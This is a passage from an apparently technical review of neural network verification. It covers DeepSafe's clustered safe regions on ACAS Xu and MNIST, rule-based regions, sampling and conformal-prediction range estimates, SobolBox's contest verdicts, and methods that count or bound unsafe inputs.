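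The description of the network also looks wrong. The preprint describes 8 hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons each, or 2,400 in total. The ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues verified have 300 in total, and *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) describes the one it studies as having six layers of 50. The preprint probably counts the input and output layers among the eight and reports the total number of neurons as the number per layer. The difference matters because exact verification of 2,400 neurons would have been a much greater achievement in 2017.

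### Which counterexamples count

In six clusters, the network gave some inputs a different label from the cluster's. For some combinations of input values, the different label might not be a real error, so Gopinath and colleagues consulted the network's developers. The developers advised them to look for counterexamples with the same relative heading and two speeds as nearby inputs that the network labels correctly.

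They therefore repeated the search on two slices of each cluster, in which only the distance and angle to the other aircraft could vary. One slice fixed the heading and speeds at their centroid values. The other fixed them at their most common combination in the cluster. If the second slice lies at distance d from the centroid, its radius must shrink to √(r² − d²) to stay inside the cluster, by Pythagoras' theorem.

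Four of the six clusters still had counterexamples. In some, the network advised a strong left turn where the cluster's label was a strong right turn, and in another it advised a strong right turn where no turn was necessary. The experts accepted these as valid errors but considered them unimportant, either border cases or cases at small range. They considered the system fairly robust.

In the other two clusters, Reluplex proved that neither slice contains a counterexample. This doesn't make those clusters safe, because their original counterexamples are still valid and a cluster may contain other realistic combinations of heading and speed that neither slice includes. The centroid slice may not match any known input, since the average of several headings may differ from all of them.

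### Results on handwritten digits

DeepSafe grouped the 60,000 MNIST training images into 4,524 clusters with more than one image and 3,029 with only one. The clusters with more than one image hold about 13 on average, compared with 375 for ACAS Xu. Gopinath and colleagues tried the ten densest clusters, again giving Reluplex 12 hours for each.

None of the ten regions was fully safe. In eight of them, Reluplex found counterexamples for all nine rival digits. In the two densest, it found them for every rival except the digit with the lowest score at the centroid. Reluplex therefore found counterexamples in 88 of 90 queries, and the preprint doesn't state whether it proved the other two safe or ran out of time. Gopinath and colleagues converted the counterexamples to images and checked them by eye. Some showed a 1 that the network labelled as an 8, a 4 or a 3.

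They found this unsurprising, because small changes are known to fool MNIST networks easily. The shape of the regions may also have contributed. For these images, the radius limits the total change over all 784 pixels, but that change can be concentrated in a few of them. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the radius r is 40. The region then includes images in which 40 black pixels have turned white, enough to draw a line 2 pixels thick and 20 long in a picture 28 pixels high. Such a line can turn one digit into another, and a network that correctly labelled the new digit would fail the check.

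### The network's label and the true label

DeepSafe assumes that every input within distance r of the centroid truly has the cluster's label l. Reluplex can prove that the network assigns l throughout this region, but it can't check whether l is correct for inputs that nobody has labelled.

The preprint conflates the label the network assigns with the true label. It first states the hypothesis in terms of the true label, then derives it from the proof that l always has the best score. That step is invalid because the proof does not involve true labels. The abstract of the 2018 version makes the same error when it describes the inputs in a safe region as "guaranteed to be classified correctly".

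The two-neuron classifier shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the right label at (0.8, 0.1) is "low", but no known example is near enough to reveal it. The verifier still proves the diamond safe, because the network answers "high" everywhere in it, including at this point, where that answer is wrong. If the network had instead learned to answer "low" there, the verifier would report that correct answer as a counterexample.

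Gopinath and colleagues recognise both risks. They write that a safe region may be invalid if the training data is not representative enough, and that irrelevant input variables can distort the clusters. They argue that clustering only has to classify correctly in the immediate neighbourhood of known examples, not across the whole input space, and they think it is accurate enough there to judge the network. That is plausible for a cluster of several hundred examples in five dimensions, but much less convincing for 13 images in 784 dimensions.

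For ACAS Xu, the hypothesis also has some outside support, since domain experts confirmed the 18 safe clusters. A computer could even check it, because these networks approximate a lookup table. Irfan, Julian and colleagues explain in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* that a related system uses the nearest table entry for points between entries. If ACAS Xu does the same, an analyst could list every entry that is nearest to some point in the ball and check that they all have the cluster's label. The 2.66 million inputs are probably the table's own entries, since their number equals 41 × 41 × 1,584 and the related table has 41 values for each of its two angles. There is no such reference for handwritten digits.

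### A diamond inside a ball

For ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues formed the clusters using Euclidean (L2) distance, which is straight-line distance, but checked them using Manhattan (L1) distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. They used L1 in the Reluplex queries because an L2 ball has a curved surface, which Reluplex can't represent with its linear pieces. In two dimensions, the points within a fixed L1 distance of a centre form a diamond, which has straight edges.

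Gopinath and colleagues justify the switch in the preprint by stating that L1 distance is never greater than L2 distance, when in fact it is never smaller. For example, the point (0.3, 0.4) is 0.7 from the origin in L1 distance and 0.5 in L2 distance. Their conclusion is still correct, because any point within L1 distance r of the centroid is also within L2 distance r. The diamond therefore lies inside the ball, and every counterexample in it belongs to the cluster. They also state that a proof then covers only the part of the cluster that Reluplex checked.

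That part is small. The five-dimensional diamond consists of 2^5 = 32 identical corner pieces, one for each combination of signs, and each piece has volume r^5/5!. Its total volume is

32·r^5/120 = (4/15)·r^5.

The L2 ball of the same radius has volume (8π²/15)·r^5, so the first volume is 1/(2π²), or about 5.1%, of the second. In the two-neuron classifier the same ratio is 2/π, or 64%, so a two-dimensional drawing makes the ratio look far more favourable than it is in five dimensions.

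Reducing the radius from R to r shrinks the region further. The ball of radius r has 40% of the original ball's volume, and the diamond has 5.1% of that, or about 2% of the original. If the examples filled the original ball evenly, around eight of the 375 in an average ACAS Xu cluster would be inside the diamond, the region that Reluplex checks. The true share may be higher, because real clusters aren't evenly filled balls and examples tend to crowd around some centroids.

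Gopinath and colleagues point out that a verifier that supports L2 distance directly would remove this loss. Forming the clusters with L1 distance, as they did for MNIST, would also make the two regions match.

### How little 18 clusters cover

The 18 safe clusters are 0.25% of the 7,100 clusters, but they could cover a larger or smaller share of the inputs that matter. Ranking by n/r raises that share because it favours clusters with many examples, while the diamonds lower it because they leave out most of each ball.

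The 45% success rate doesn't apply to the unchecked clusters. Gopinath and colleagues chose the 40 densest clusters because they expected consistent labels there, so the rate for the others would probably be lower. No candidate region covers the space outside the balls, including the boundaries between advisories, where errors are most likely.

Part of the shortfall comes from the solver. Checking all 7,100 clusters at 12 hours each could have taken almost ten years on one machine. Checking four rival labels in each cluster takes 28,400 queries. If these are no harder than the ACAS Xu tasks in the 2026 contest, which the best tools settled within 116 seconds each, one machine could now finish them in about 38 days.

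### Ruling out one particular mistake

Even when the verifier can't prove a region safe against every wrong label, it may prove that one particular wrong label never outscores the expected label there. Gopinath and colleagues call this targeted robustness. They give the example of a car that recognises traffic lights. Mistaking a green light for yellow may be tolerable, but the developers may want a proof that the network never mistakes green for red, or red for green.

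The nine partly settled ACAS Xu clusters have guarantees of this kind. Suppose the expected advisory is a strong right turn. A proof that "strong left" never outscores it rules out a turn in the opposite direction, even if the verifier never settles the query for "weak right". An ordinary safe-or-unsafe verdict would not include that information.

The guarantee applies to one wrong label, and the network may still choose another. It is also stricter than necessary for excluding that label. In the earlier case with scores of 3, 4 and 5, the rival outscores the expected label, so the check fails even though the network doesn't choose the rival. An engineer who only wants to exclude one advisory could check whether it ever has the best score, which would allow more proofs to succeed.

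Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, apply the idea to a network that predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast. Their guidance is part of SafeSCAD, a project on cars that share control with a human driver. One possible specification is that the network never labels a fast driver as slow within a given distance of a known input. If the car hands over control based on this prediction, mistaking a slow driver for a fast one is probably more dangerous, and checking for that mistake needs a separate query.

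### Letting the proof set the radius

Grese and Pasareanu also change how the radius is chosen. DeepSafe sets it from the data and then checks the whole region, so a single counterexample near the edge leaves the cluster unproved. They instead look for the smallest change to the centroid that alters the network's label, and use it to set a "verified radius". In the two-neuron classifier, the nearest point to (0.8, 0) where "high" no longer leads is (0.5, 0), so any radius below 0.3 is safe. DeepSafe's radius of 0.2 gives a region with less than half the area of one with radius 0.3.

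This produces a safe region for every cluster whose centroid the network labels as expected, though some regions may be tiny. It also weakens the link to the data, because a radius set by the network's behaviour can extend the ball past the examples that justified its label. Keeping the smaller of the two radii would avoid this.

Grese and Pasareanu suggest that such regions could serve as guards while the network is running. A guard would measure the distance from each new input to the stored centroids and report whether the input lies in a verified region. The network already supplies the label, and the guard adds the knowledge that similar inputs get the same one, which is useful if the sensor readings are slightly off.

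### Random boxes instead of the densest balls

Irfan and colleagues, including DeepSafe co-author Clark Barrett, replaced the balls with boxes and the ranking with a random sample. They studied 45 networks for small drones, with more than 810,000 labelled points per network. Each network had five inputs and 150 ReLU neurons.

Their method joins neighbouring points with the same label into clusters and covers each cluster with boxes. It extends a box to a new point only if the larger box contains no points from outside the cluster, so a box never includes a known example with a different label. By design, the boxes leave gaps along the boundaries between labels. They also leave some gaps inside clusters, a problem the researchers left for future work.

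If the program finds a counterexample in a box, it cuts the box into four pieces, checks each one, and keeps cutting the pieces that fail until every side is down to 5% of that variable's full range. The box's "robust volume ratio" is the share of its volume in pieces that passed. Since a failed piece may be mostly safe, the true safe share is at least this high.

Irfan and colleagues drew about 1% of the boxes at random (36,375) and analysed every one to completion, with a median solving time of 3 seconds. The boxes aren't the only reason for this speed, since the networks have half as many neurons as those of ACAS Xu and the verifier was Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Every network had counterexamples, but the median network was robust in 99.66% of its boxes, and 41 of the 45 networks were robust in more than 95%. One network was robust in only 67.03%.

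Checking a random sample of boxes, rather than the 40 densest clusters, makes it possible to estimate the results for the unchecked boxes. The estimate still doesn't cover the points between boxes, including those near the boundaries.

### Regions defined by neurons

Balls and boxes in the input space suit five aircraft measurements better than 784 pixels, because two pictures of the same digit can be far apart in pixel space. The DeepSafe preprint already noted that many single-example clusters in a crowded area may be a sign of irrelevant input variables. In that case, it suggested clustering on values from a later layer of the network, where fewer and more relevant variables remain.

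In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues used the on-or-off states of neurons to define the regions. One of their methods starts from a single input and its complete activation pattern, which gives the state of every neuron. It treats these states as conditions and drops them, beginning with the last layer, as long as Reluplex can still prove the label from those that remain. The remaining conditions define a polyhedron of inputs. With n layers of at most m neurons each, this takes no more than n + m calls to Reluplex, but the polyhedra are often so small that they contain few known examples besides the starting input.

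The other method looks for patterns in only one layer. It runs the network on many known inputs, records which neurons in that layer are on, and trains a decision tree to predict the label from those states. A path through the tree gives a rule such as "if neuron 3 is on and neuron 7 is off, the label is clear of conflict". Rules that no known input contradicts go to the verifier, starting with those that match the most inputs. Because a rule doesn't constrain neurons in earlier layers, it can cover many separate polyhedra in the input space.

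On an ACAS Xu network, one rule for "clear of conflict" matched 109,417 of 384,221 known inputs, or 28%. Reluplex proved only a stricter version of the rule, with conditions added over two rounds of tightening. That proof finished within 5 minutes. Gopinath and colleagues also proved 3,600 of the polyhedra behind the rule individually, in about a minute each on average. These polyhedra contained 5,532 known inputs, an average of about 1.5 each.

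A proved rule can also help verify a region that an engineer has specified. To prove that every input in region A gets a certain label, the verifier can show that every input in A satisfies the rule, and that the rule implies the label. For one ACAS Xu property, the two steps took 2 and 5 minutes, compared with 31 minutes for the direct proof. The engineer chooses the region and the data are used only to find the rule, so the worst a badly chosen rule can do is make the proof fail.

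On-or-off states are sometimes too coarse to imply a label. In the two-neuron classifier, both neurons are on in the whole right-hand quarter of the square, where y runs from 0 to 2, so that pattern doesn't imply "high". *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) also allows rules with numerical thresholds. Here, if both neurons output more than 0.5, y is above 1 and the label is "high". This rule covers a triangle with an area of 0.25, about three times that of the diamond in the DeepSafe example.

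The tool Prophecy automates the decision-tree method and uses Marabou for the proofs. One of its rules for an MNIST network predicts, from neurons in a layer of 32, that the network will correctly label an image as a 2. The rule held for all 917 training images it matched, but its precision on new images was 94.66%. A rule for the digit 5 had no exceptions on new images and matched 78% of the 5s that the network got right, but it is based on the layer with the ten output scores, so it comes close to restating the network's decision.

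These rules predict that the network's label will be correct, but Marabou checks only which label the network gives. Its proofs therefore still do not show that the label is correct, even though the regions are now based on the network's own features.

A successful proof in Prophecy can also cover far fewer inputs than the rule does. The tool first draws two boxes around the known examples that match the rule, one in the input space and one in the space of the layer's values, and tries to prove the label for inputs inside both. An input can satisfy the rule and still lie outside these boxes. For any rival label that the verifier can't exclude, the tool next fixes the layer's values to those of a single example, and if that also fails, it fixes the input itself. This last attempt always succeeds, but it proves no more than running the network once on that input would. The proof may therefore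 exclude some rival labels over the two boxes and others only at a single point, and the label is guaranteed only on the smallest region used.

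## Estimating the range from samples

A verifier analyzes the network's weights, which gets harder as the network grows. Sampling methods only run the network on inputs from the region and infer a range from the outputs, so they can handle networks far too large for any exact verifier. Sound interval or linear bounds may be too wide, but a range read directly off sampled outputs can only be exact or too narrow.

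### How often samples miss the top

How far the largest sampled output falls short of the true maximum depends on how rare the high outputs are. In the two-neuron example, where the true maximum is 2, suppose a tester draws inputs uniformly from the square. Outputs above 1.9 come from three places:

- In the right-hand quarter, y = 2·x1, so x1 must exceed 0.95. At each x1 the quarter is 2·x1 high, which gives this strip an area of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.
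- In the upper quarter, y = x1 + x2 exceeds 1.9 only in a small triangle at the corner (1, 1), with base 0.1, height 0.05 and area 0.0025.
- The lower quarter has a matching triangle at (1, −1).

The total area is 0.1025 and the square's area is 4, so 2.56% of inputs give an output above 1.9. The chance that 100 independent samples all miss these inputs is (1 − 0.0256)^100, or about 7.5%. In that case, a tester would report a maximum below 1.9.

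### What a clean run of samples proves

Although samples can't prove that a specification holds, they can limit how often it fails. Suppose a random input violates it with probability p. One sample misses the violations with probability 1 − p, and N independent samples all miss them with probability (1 − p)^N. The tester picks a small number δ and takes enough samples that

(1 − p)^N ≤ δ.

If none of the samples violates the specification, the tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that the violation probability is below p. The confidence describes the procedure, meaning that if the violation probability were p or higher, at most a fraction δ of such tests would find no violations.

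For p = δ = 0.001, the formula requires 6,905 samples, regardless of the network's size. Lowering p to one in a million raises the number to about 6.9 million.

The same reasoning works without a limit chosen in advance. After 6,905 samples, a tester can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.1% of inputs give an output above the largest one seen. In the two-neuron example, the top 0.1% of outputs starts at about 1.996, so the sampled maximum will almost certainly be at least 1.996. The tester needs about 9,230 samples to be equally confident that at most 0.1% of inputs give an output either above the largest or below the smallest one seen.

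Each test needs new samples. If developers find a violation, retrain the network and test it again on the same inputs, the formula no longer applies, even if the result is clean, because they have fitted the network to those inputs.

### Adversaries and changed inputs

The probability p refers to the distribution the tester sampled from. Uniform sampling put the share of the two-neuron network's outputs above 1.9 at 2.56%, which is correct for uniformly distributed inputs. But if x1 always lies between 0.95 and 1 when the network is in use, every output exceeds 1.9.

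An adversary can choose inputs instead of drawing them at random, and the gap between the largest output it can reach and the largest one found by sampling grows with the number of input dimensions. For example, a network that adds up 784 numbers, each between −1 and 1, has a maximum output of 784, reached when every number is 1. If the numbers are drawn uniformly at random, positive and negative values nearly cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of about 16. The largest of 6,905 samples would be around 60. Very few random inputs would give more than that, but an adversary can reach 784 by following the gradient.

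### Simulated annealing

A search that moves towards extreme outputs should come closer to the true range than random sampling. *A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated annealing, a standard method for functions with many local minima. To find the minimum, the algorithm starts at a random input and repeatedly proposes a random step. If the step leaves the input box, the algorithm reflects it back inside. It accepts any step that lowers the output, and accepts one that raises the output by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The temperature T starts high, so the search can escape local minima, and then falls until the search accepts almost only improvements. The algorithm returns the lowest output it has visited. Running it on −y gives the maximum.

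Rojas and colleagues define their task as finding an interval that contains every output, but their algorithm doesn't guarantee this. Both ends of its interval are outputs it visited, so the interval lies inside the true range and equals it only if the search finds both extremes exactly. On the two-neuron example, a run might return 1.998 as the maximum. A limit of 1.999 would then look safe, although every input on the right-hand edge violates it. Sherlock's local search has the same weakness, but its global search compensates for it.

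The paper proves that, as the number of steps goes to infinity, the output at the current input converges in probability to the true minimum. The theorem gives no rate, so a user can't use it to determine how far a finished run may be from the minimum. Rojas and colleagues explain that any rate would depend on the shape of the function, which is unknown when only its outputs are available. The theorem also allows the temperature to fall by a constant factor at each stage, although the paper notes that the classical guarantees are for logarithmic cooling, which is far slower.

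The experiments also don't establish how accurate the method is. Rojas and colleagues trained networks to imitate three functions with known minima, two with two inputs and one with three, and report that the search converged to those minima. But the method is supposed to find the network's minimum, which can differ from the function's because the network only approximates the function. The network trained on the Ackley function, whose minimum is 0, has a mean absolute error of about 1. Part of that error may come from test points outside the training region, but reaching a value near 0 still doesn't show that the network has no lower output. An exact check was probably feasible, since this network has two inputs and about 1,300 neurons, a size that Sherlock could already handle in 2017.

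The paper justifies searching without gradients by saying that only a deep network's output at each point is available. This is true when the network is behind a remote interface, but anyone who has the weights can compute the gradient, as Sherlock does.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction turns samples into a range that contains the output for a stated share of random inputs. It works with any network and any number of outputs. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, build on the following procedure:

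1. Draw a first batch of inputs from the region and run the network on them. For each output, record the average c and the largest distance τ from that average.
2. Draw a second, independent batch of m inputs. For each run, divide every output's distance from its c by its τ, and keep only the largest of these ratios. The literature calls this number the nonconformity score.
3. Sort the m ratios and take the one at position ℓ from the bottom, R.
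4. Return the box in which each output lies between c − τR and c + τR.

A new run falls inside the box exactly when its ratio is at most R. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the second batch, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the sorted order. The run therefore falls inside the box with probability at least ℓ/(m + 1), however complicated the network is.

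That probability is an average over all the batches the tester might have drawn. An unlucky batch gives a box that holds for fewer inputs. Hashemi and colleagues therefore state two numbers, a share of inputs and the confidence that the box holds for at least that share. The actual share varies from batch to batch according to a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ, which determines the confidence. For example, with m = 200,000 and ℓ = 199,998, the box holds for more than 99.99% of inputs with a confidence above 99.9999%. Choosing ℓ = m gives the earlier formula (1 − p)^N.

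In the two-neuron example, the average output over the square is 2/3. With m = 999 and ℓ = 990, the conformal range should contain the output for about 99% of inputs, and would typically be [−0.63, 1.96]. This range is too narrow at the top, because outputs reach 2. It is also symmetric about the average, which makes it too wide at the bottom, where it includes negative numbers that the network never outputs.

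### Eight million outputs at once

Semantic segmentation networks label every pixel of an image, for example as "road" or "pedestrian". For CamVid, a collection of street scenes, the network computes 12 scores for each of 720 × 960 pixels, or 8,294,400 outputs. A pixel counts as robust if the lowest possible score of its original label is higher than the highest possible score of every other label.

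Keeping a single ratio for each run lets one guarantee cover all pixels together. A method that certifies pixels separately has to add up their failure probabilities. To keep the total below 0.001 for 691,200 pixels, it would need each pixel's failure probability to be about one in 700 million.

Using a single ratio also makes the box loose, because a large deviation in one output raises R and widens the box in every direction. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, the documentation for the verification tool NNV, adds that a box fits the true shape of the output set poorly when the network has many outputs.

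Hashemi and colleagues first reduced this looseness with a surrogate, a small ReLU network trained to imitate the large one. They compute a sound set of outputs for the surrogate, use conformal prediction to put a box around the difference between the two networks' outputs, and enlarge the set by that box. The differences are usually much smaller than the outputs, so the box is smaller than one around the outputs themselves. But the sound computation fails when many pixels can change.

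In a follow-up paper, *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) remove the surrogate network. They sample a few thousand outputs and form their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A "clipping block" then moves any new output to the nearest point of this hull. Clipped outputs always lie in the hull, so bounding them takes no further computation, and conformal prediction only has to bound how far clipping moves an output. To keep clipping computationally feasible, they first compress the outputs to the few directions in which the samples vary most, and the box must also account for the compression error.

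| Images | Network parameters | Outputs | Runs in second batch | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 8,000 | 5.6 minutes |
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 8,000 | 9.8 minutes |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 8,294,400 | 8,000 | 18.3 minutes |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 2,490,368 | 921 | 3.5 minutes |

The first three results hold for at least 99.9% of random changes to an image, with 99.7% confidence. The Cityscapes result uses the plain box and holds for at least 99%. The time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run and the number of runs, and hardly at all on how many pixels change or by how much.

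### A comparison between two kinds of guarantee

On Cityscapes, Hashemi and colleagues compare their conformal box with randomised smoothing, which runs a network on many noisy copies of an image and gives each pixel the most common label. Over 200 images, the conformal method left 0.06% to 0.08% of pixels undecided, while an adaptive smoothing method left 5% to 28% and an earlier smoothing method left 7% to 39%.

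The two methods guarantee different things, so these figures don't show that conformal prediction is stronger. Smoothing gives a guarantee for every image within a given distance of the original, including the one an adversary would choose, although it applies to the smoothed network rather than the original network. The conformal guarantee covers images drawn uniformly at random from within that distance. Hashemi and colleagues point out this difference, but its effect is larger than their discussion suggests. A Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million input values, and a random change is spread over all of them. At the largest radius in the comparison, 0.82, each value typically changes by about 0.0003. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than a tenth of one brightness step, so nearly all pixels should keep their labels. The smoothing methods add noise at least 1,500 times as strong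 to each value, and an adversary could put the whole change of 0.82 into a single pixel.

Hashemi and colleagues suggest using a robust version of conformal prediction to extend the method to other distributions, but leave this for future work. The extension would help if the inputs shift moderately. An adversary who picks a single input is much harder to guard against, because that input can have probability zero under the sampled distribution.

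### Conformal prediction in NNV

NNV, developed at Vanderbilt University, is mainly a sound verifier based on star sets. Kaulen and colleagues report that for the 2025 verification contest it also included the conformal method, for networks and input regions too large for its other techniques. Its Python successor, n2v, also offered a conformal method in 2026.

The contest has no verdict for "holds for 99.9% of inputs", because its specifications cover every input in a region. The published counts don't separate verdicts based on star sets from any based on conformal prediction. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded 1,028 "holds" verdicts for NNV and 632 for n2v, and judged none of them wrong. This is a good record, but a statistical result is still not a proof, so a user who needs a proof should check which method produced the verdict.

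### Sampled limits inside linear bounds

Sampling can also speed up a conventional verifier. Linear bounds such as CROWN's depend on a lower and an upper limit for each hidden neuron's sum, and in deep networks these limits are often much too wide. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) replace these limits with the smallest and largest sums observed on random inputs and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

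Their small worked example has two inputs, one between −2 and 2 and the other between −1 and 3. Interval propagation bounds one sum in the second hidden layer between −36 and 28, but the sum never exceeds 22. Using 22 as the upper limit shrinks the widest gap between the ReLU and its upper line from 15.8 to 13.7. Sampling would find a value close to 22. In a deeper network, such reductions add up from layer to layer.

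Sampled limits are slightly too narrow, so the lines may no longer enclose the ReLU. If the samples in the two-neuron example put the first neuron's sum between −1.9 and 1.9, the upper line becomes z/2 + 0.95. At z = 2, this line gives 1.95 but the neuron outputs 2, so the resulting bound on that neuron would be wrong.

Marzari and colleagues estimate the output range in two stages. They first use a 1940s result on tolerance limits by the statistician Samuel Wilks, which is close to the (1 − p)^N formula, to bound the share of inputs whose outputs fall outside the sampled range. This result doesn't bound how far outside the outputs fall, so they then use extreme value theory, which estimates a distribution's most extreme values from the largest ones observed, to bound the size of the error. They report a confidence of at least 99%.

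This second stage works only if the sampled values are informative about the unseen extremes. They may not be if there is a narrow spike like the one described at the start. If a neuron's sum is slightly negative everywhere except on a tiny interval where it jumps to 1,000, all the samples will probably be negative. The method then treats the neuron as always off, and the error can't be detected from the samples.

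On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the method certified input changes up to 3.31 times as large as those certified by PROVEN, an earlier probabilistic verifier, up to 2.26 times as large as those from randomised smoothing, and up to 3.62 times as large as those from sound verifiers. Sound verifiers prove a stronger claim, so the last figure measures how much larger the certified changes can be when a user accepts a small risk of error. Marzari and colleagues present their method as a complement to sound verifiers for hard cases in which those verifiers return no answer.

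### SobolBox

The verification contest allows a rare comparison of sampling with proofs, because one of its tools, SobolBox, decides whether specifications hold without computing a sound bound. SobolBox samples evenly spread points from a fixed pattern called a Sobol sequence, refines the best ones by local search, and compares the resulting output range with the specification. It returns a counterexample if it finds a violation, and reports that the specification holds if the range excludes one.

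SobolBox's developer describes its "holds" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", but that confidence isn't quantified. The formula (1 − p)^N doesn't apply, because Sobol points are not independent random samples, and local optimisation changes their distribution further.

| Regular track | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance 0.000001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted "violated" verdicts | 317 | 317 | 355 |
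| Accepted "holds" verdicts | 1,122 | 740 | 204 |
| Wrong or unsupported verdicts | 55 | 437 | 2 |

The official 2025 ranking used no tolerance, so a counterexample counted only if it violated the specification when the organisers ran the network. By that standard, SobolBox had 55 verdicts that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with seven for all the other tools combined.

Kaulen and colleagues also scored the contest with a tolerance of one millionth, because rounding can make the same counterexample succeed on one machine and fail on another. SobolBox then lost 382 of its accepted "holds" verdicts, about a third. Some of these may not be real errors, since a tolerance can refute a true specification that holds by a tiny margin. However, α,β-CROWN had no wrong verdicts under either standard, so it can't have reported any of those 382 specifications as proved. Many of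 them are probably false, with violations so slight or rare that SobolBox's search missed them.

For 2026, SobolBox's developer added particle swarm optimisation, in which many search points move through the box and share their best results. The tool now also looks for counterexamples around each optimum it finds. It no longer returns "holds" for networks with binary inputs and outputs.

It's hard to tell how much SobolBox improved from the drop to two wrong verdicts, because it gave far fewer "holds" verdicts in 2026 and the rules changed in its favour. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample that violates the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001 no longer counts against a tool that answered "holds". Borderline cases like those behind the 437 may therefore have gone unpenalised. The organisers also usually learn that a "holds" verdict is wrong only when another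 tool produces a valid counterexample, so SobolBox made at least two errors and may have made more.

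## Measuring how much of the input space is safe

A counterexample doesn't show how common violations are. A verifier returns the same result whether a network breaks a limit in one small corner of a region or nearly everywhere in it. DeepSafe's safe clusters likewise cover an unknown share of the inputs that matter. Several later methods try to measure the safe share of the input space, by volume or by probability.

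The two-neuron example never exceeds 2.5 on its square, so its safe share for that limit is 100%. With a limit of 1.5, a verifier would return "violated". In the right-hand quarter, where y = 2·x1, the output exceeds this limit when x1 is above 0.75, which covers an area of 0.4375. The upper and lower quarters each add a triangle of area 0.0625. The total violating area is 0.5625 and the square's area is 4, so 14.1% of the square violates the limit and 85.9% is safe.

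### Counting violations

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) define the task as counting the inputs in a region that violate a specification. A continuous region contains infinitely many inputs, so they round each input to a fixed number of decimals. The violation rate is the count divided by the number of rounded inputs in the region.

The exact algorithm uses an ordinary verifier to check whether any input in the region violates the specification and whether any input satisfies it. If none violates it, the whole region is safe, and if none satisfies it, the whole region is unsafe. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the region in half and repeats both checks on each half. In a small example with 10,201 possible inputs, it finds 8,951 violations, a rate of 87.7%.

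Counting violations is at least as hard as finding one, because a count above zero means that one exists. Counting is probably much harder, since a single violation is quick to check but nobody knows a comparably short way to confirm that there are exactly 8,951. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting solutions, where each solution is quick to check. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in #P.

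The hardness proof reuses the 3-SAT encoding of Katz and colleagues. When inputs are limited to 0 and 1, each assignment that satisfies the formula corresponds to exactly one input with the required output, so counting those inputs is as hard as counting satisfying assignments, which is #P-hard. Like the original proof, this one fails for inputs between 0 and 1, because "A or B or C" counts as true when A and B are both 0.5. The result still holds for volumes, because a steep ReLU ramp can round each input to 0 or 1 except in a very thin band. Each satisfying assignment of n variables then fills almost exactly 1/2^n of the input cube, so a precise enough volume gives the number of satisfying assignments.

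The exact algorithm took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours. The same paper therefore offers a randomised method, CountingProVe. It repeatedly cuts the region so that half of the sampled violations fall on each side, then keeps one side at random. When the remaining piece is small enough, it counts the violations there exactly. After s cuts, it multiplies the count by 2^s and lowers the result slightly. Each run overestimates the true number of violations with a probability below 2^(−0.02), so the smallest result of 350 runs is too high with a probability below 2^(−7), or 0.8%. Applying the method to the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the number of violations.

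One ACAS Xu property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. On one network, CountingProVe took four hours to estimate that the violation rate was between 2.35% and 5.22%. Plain sampling is faster and more precise. A later paper tested a million random inputs in half a second and estimated the same rate at 2.65%, with a 99% margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points. Both results are statistical, so CountingProVe's longer run gave no stronger guarantee. But plain sampling doesn't show where the safe inputs are.

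### ε-ProVe

That later paper is by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024. Its method, ε-ProVe, returns a list of boxes that should be safe. It first adds a layer to the network so that the output is a margin, with negative values for violations, and then proceeds as follows:

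1. Take a box, starting with the whole region, and run the network on n random inputs from it.
2. If the smallest output is at least 0, save the box as safe.
3. If the largest output is negative, save it as unsafe.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in two and test each part with new samples.
5. Stop cutting when a box reaches a minimum size, and leave it out of the safe list.

The sampled minimum and maximum are Wilks's tolerance limits, so the zero-violation formula applies. If more than a fraction 1 − R of a box is unsafe, the probability that all n samples miss the unsafe part is below R^n. Marzari and colleagues set R to 99.5% and n to 3,500, which lets them state with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of each returned box is unsafe.

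So a returned box may contain unsafe inputs. Suppose the limit in the two-neuron example is 1.999. About 0.025% of the square then violates it, including the whole right-hand edge. There is a 42% chance that all 3,500 samples would miss these violations, and ε-ProVe would then return the entire square as one safe box. The guarantee would still hold, because 0.025% is below the 0.5% it allows.

An exact counter checked all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe returned for one two-input network and found violations in two of them, filling 0.031% of one box and 0.049% of the other. The paper compares these figures with an allowance of 0.05%, but R = 99.5% allows 0.5%.

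The stated confidence is slightly too high. The proof corrects for the number of boxes ε-ProVe returns, but it should correct for the number tested, because each test is another chance for an unsafe box to pass by luck. The experiments allowed up to 18 successive cuts, which can produce about 524,000 tests. In that worst case, the confidence falls from 99.9% to about 98.7%.

| Network | Inputs | Boxes | Share in safe boxes | Safe share by another method | Time |
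|---|---|---|---|---|---|
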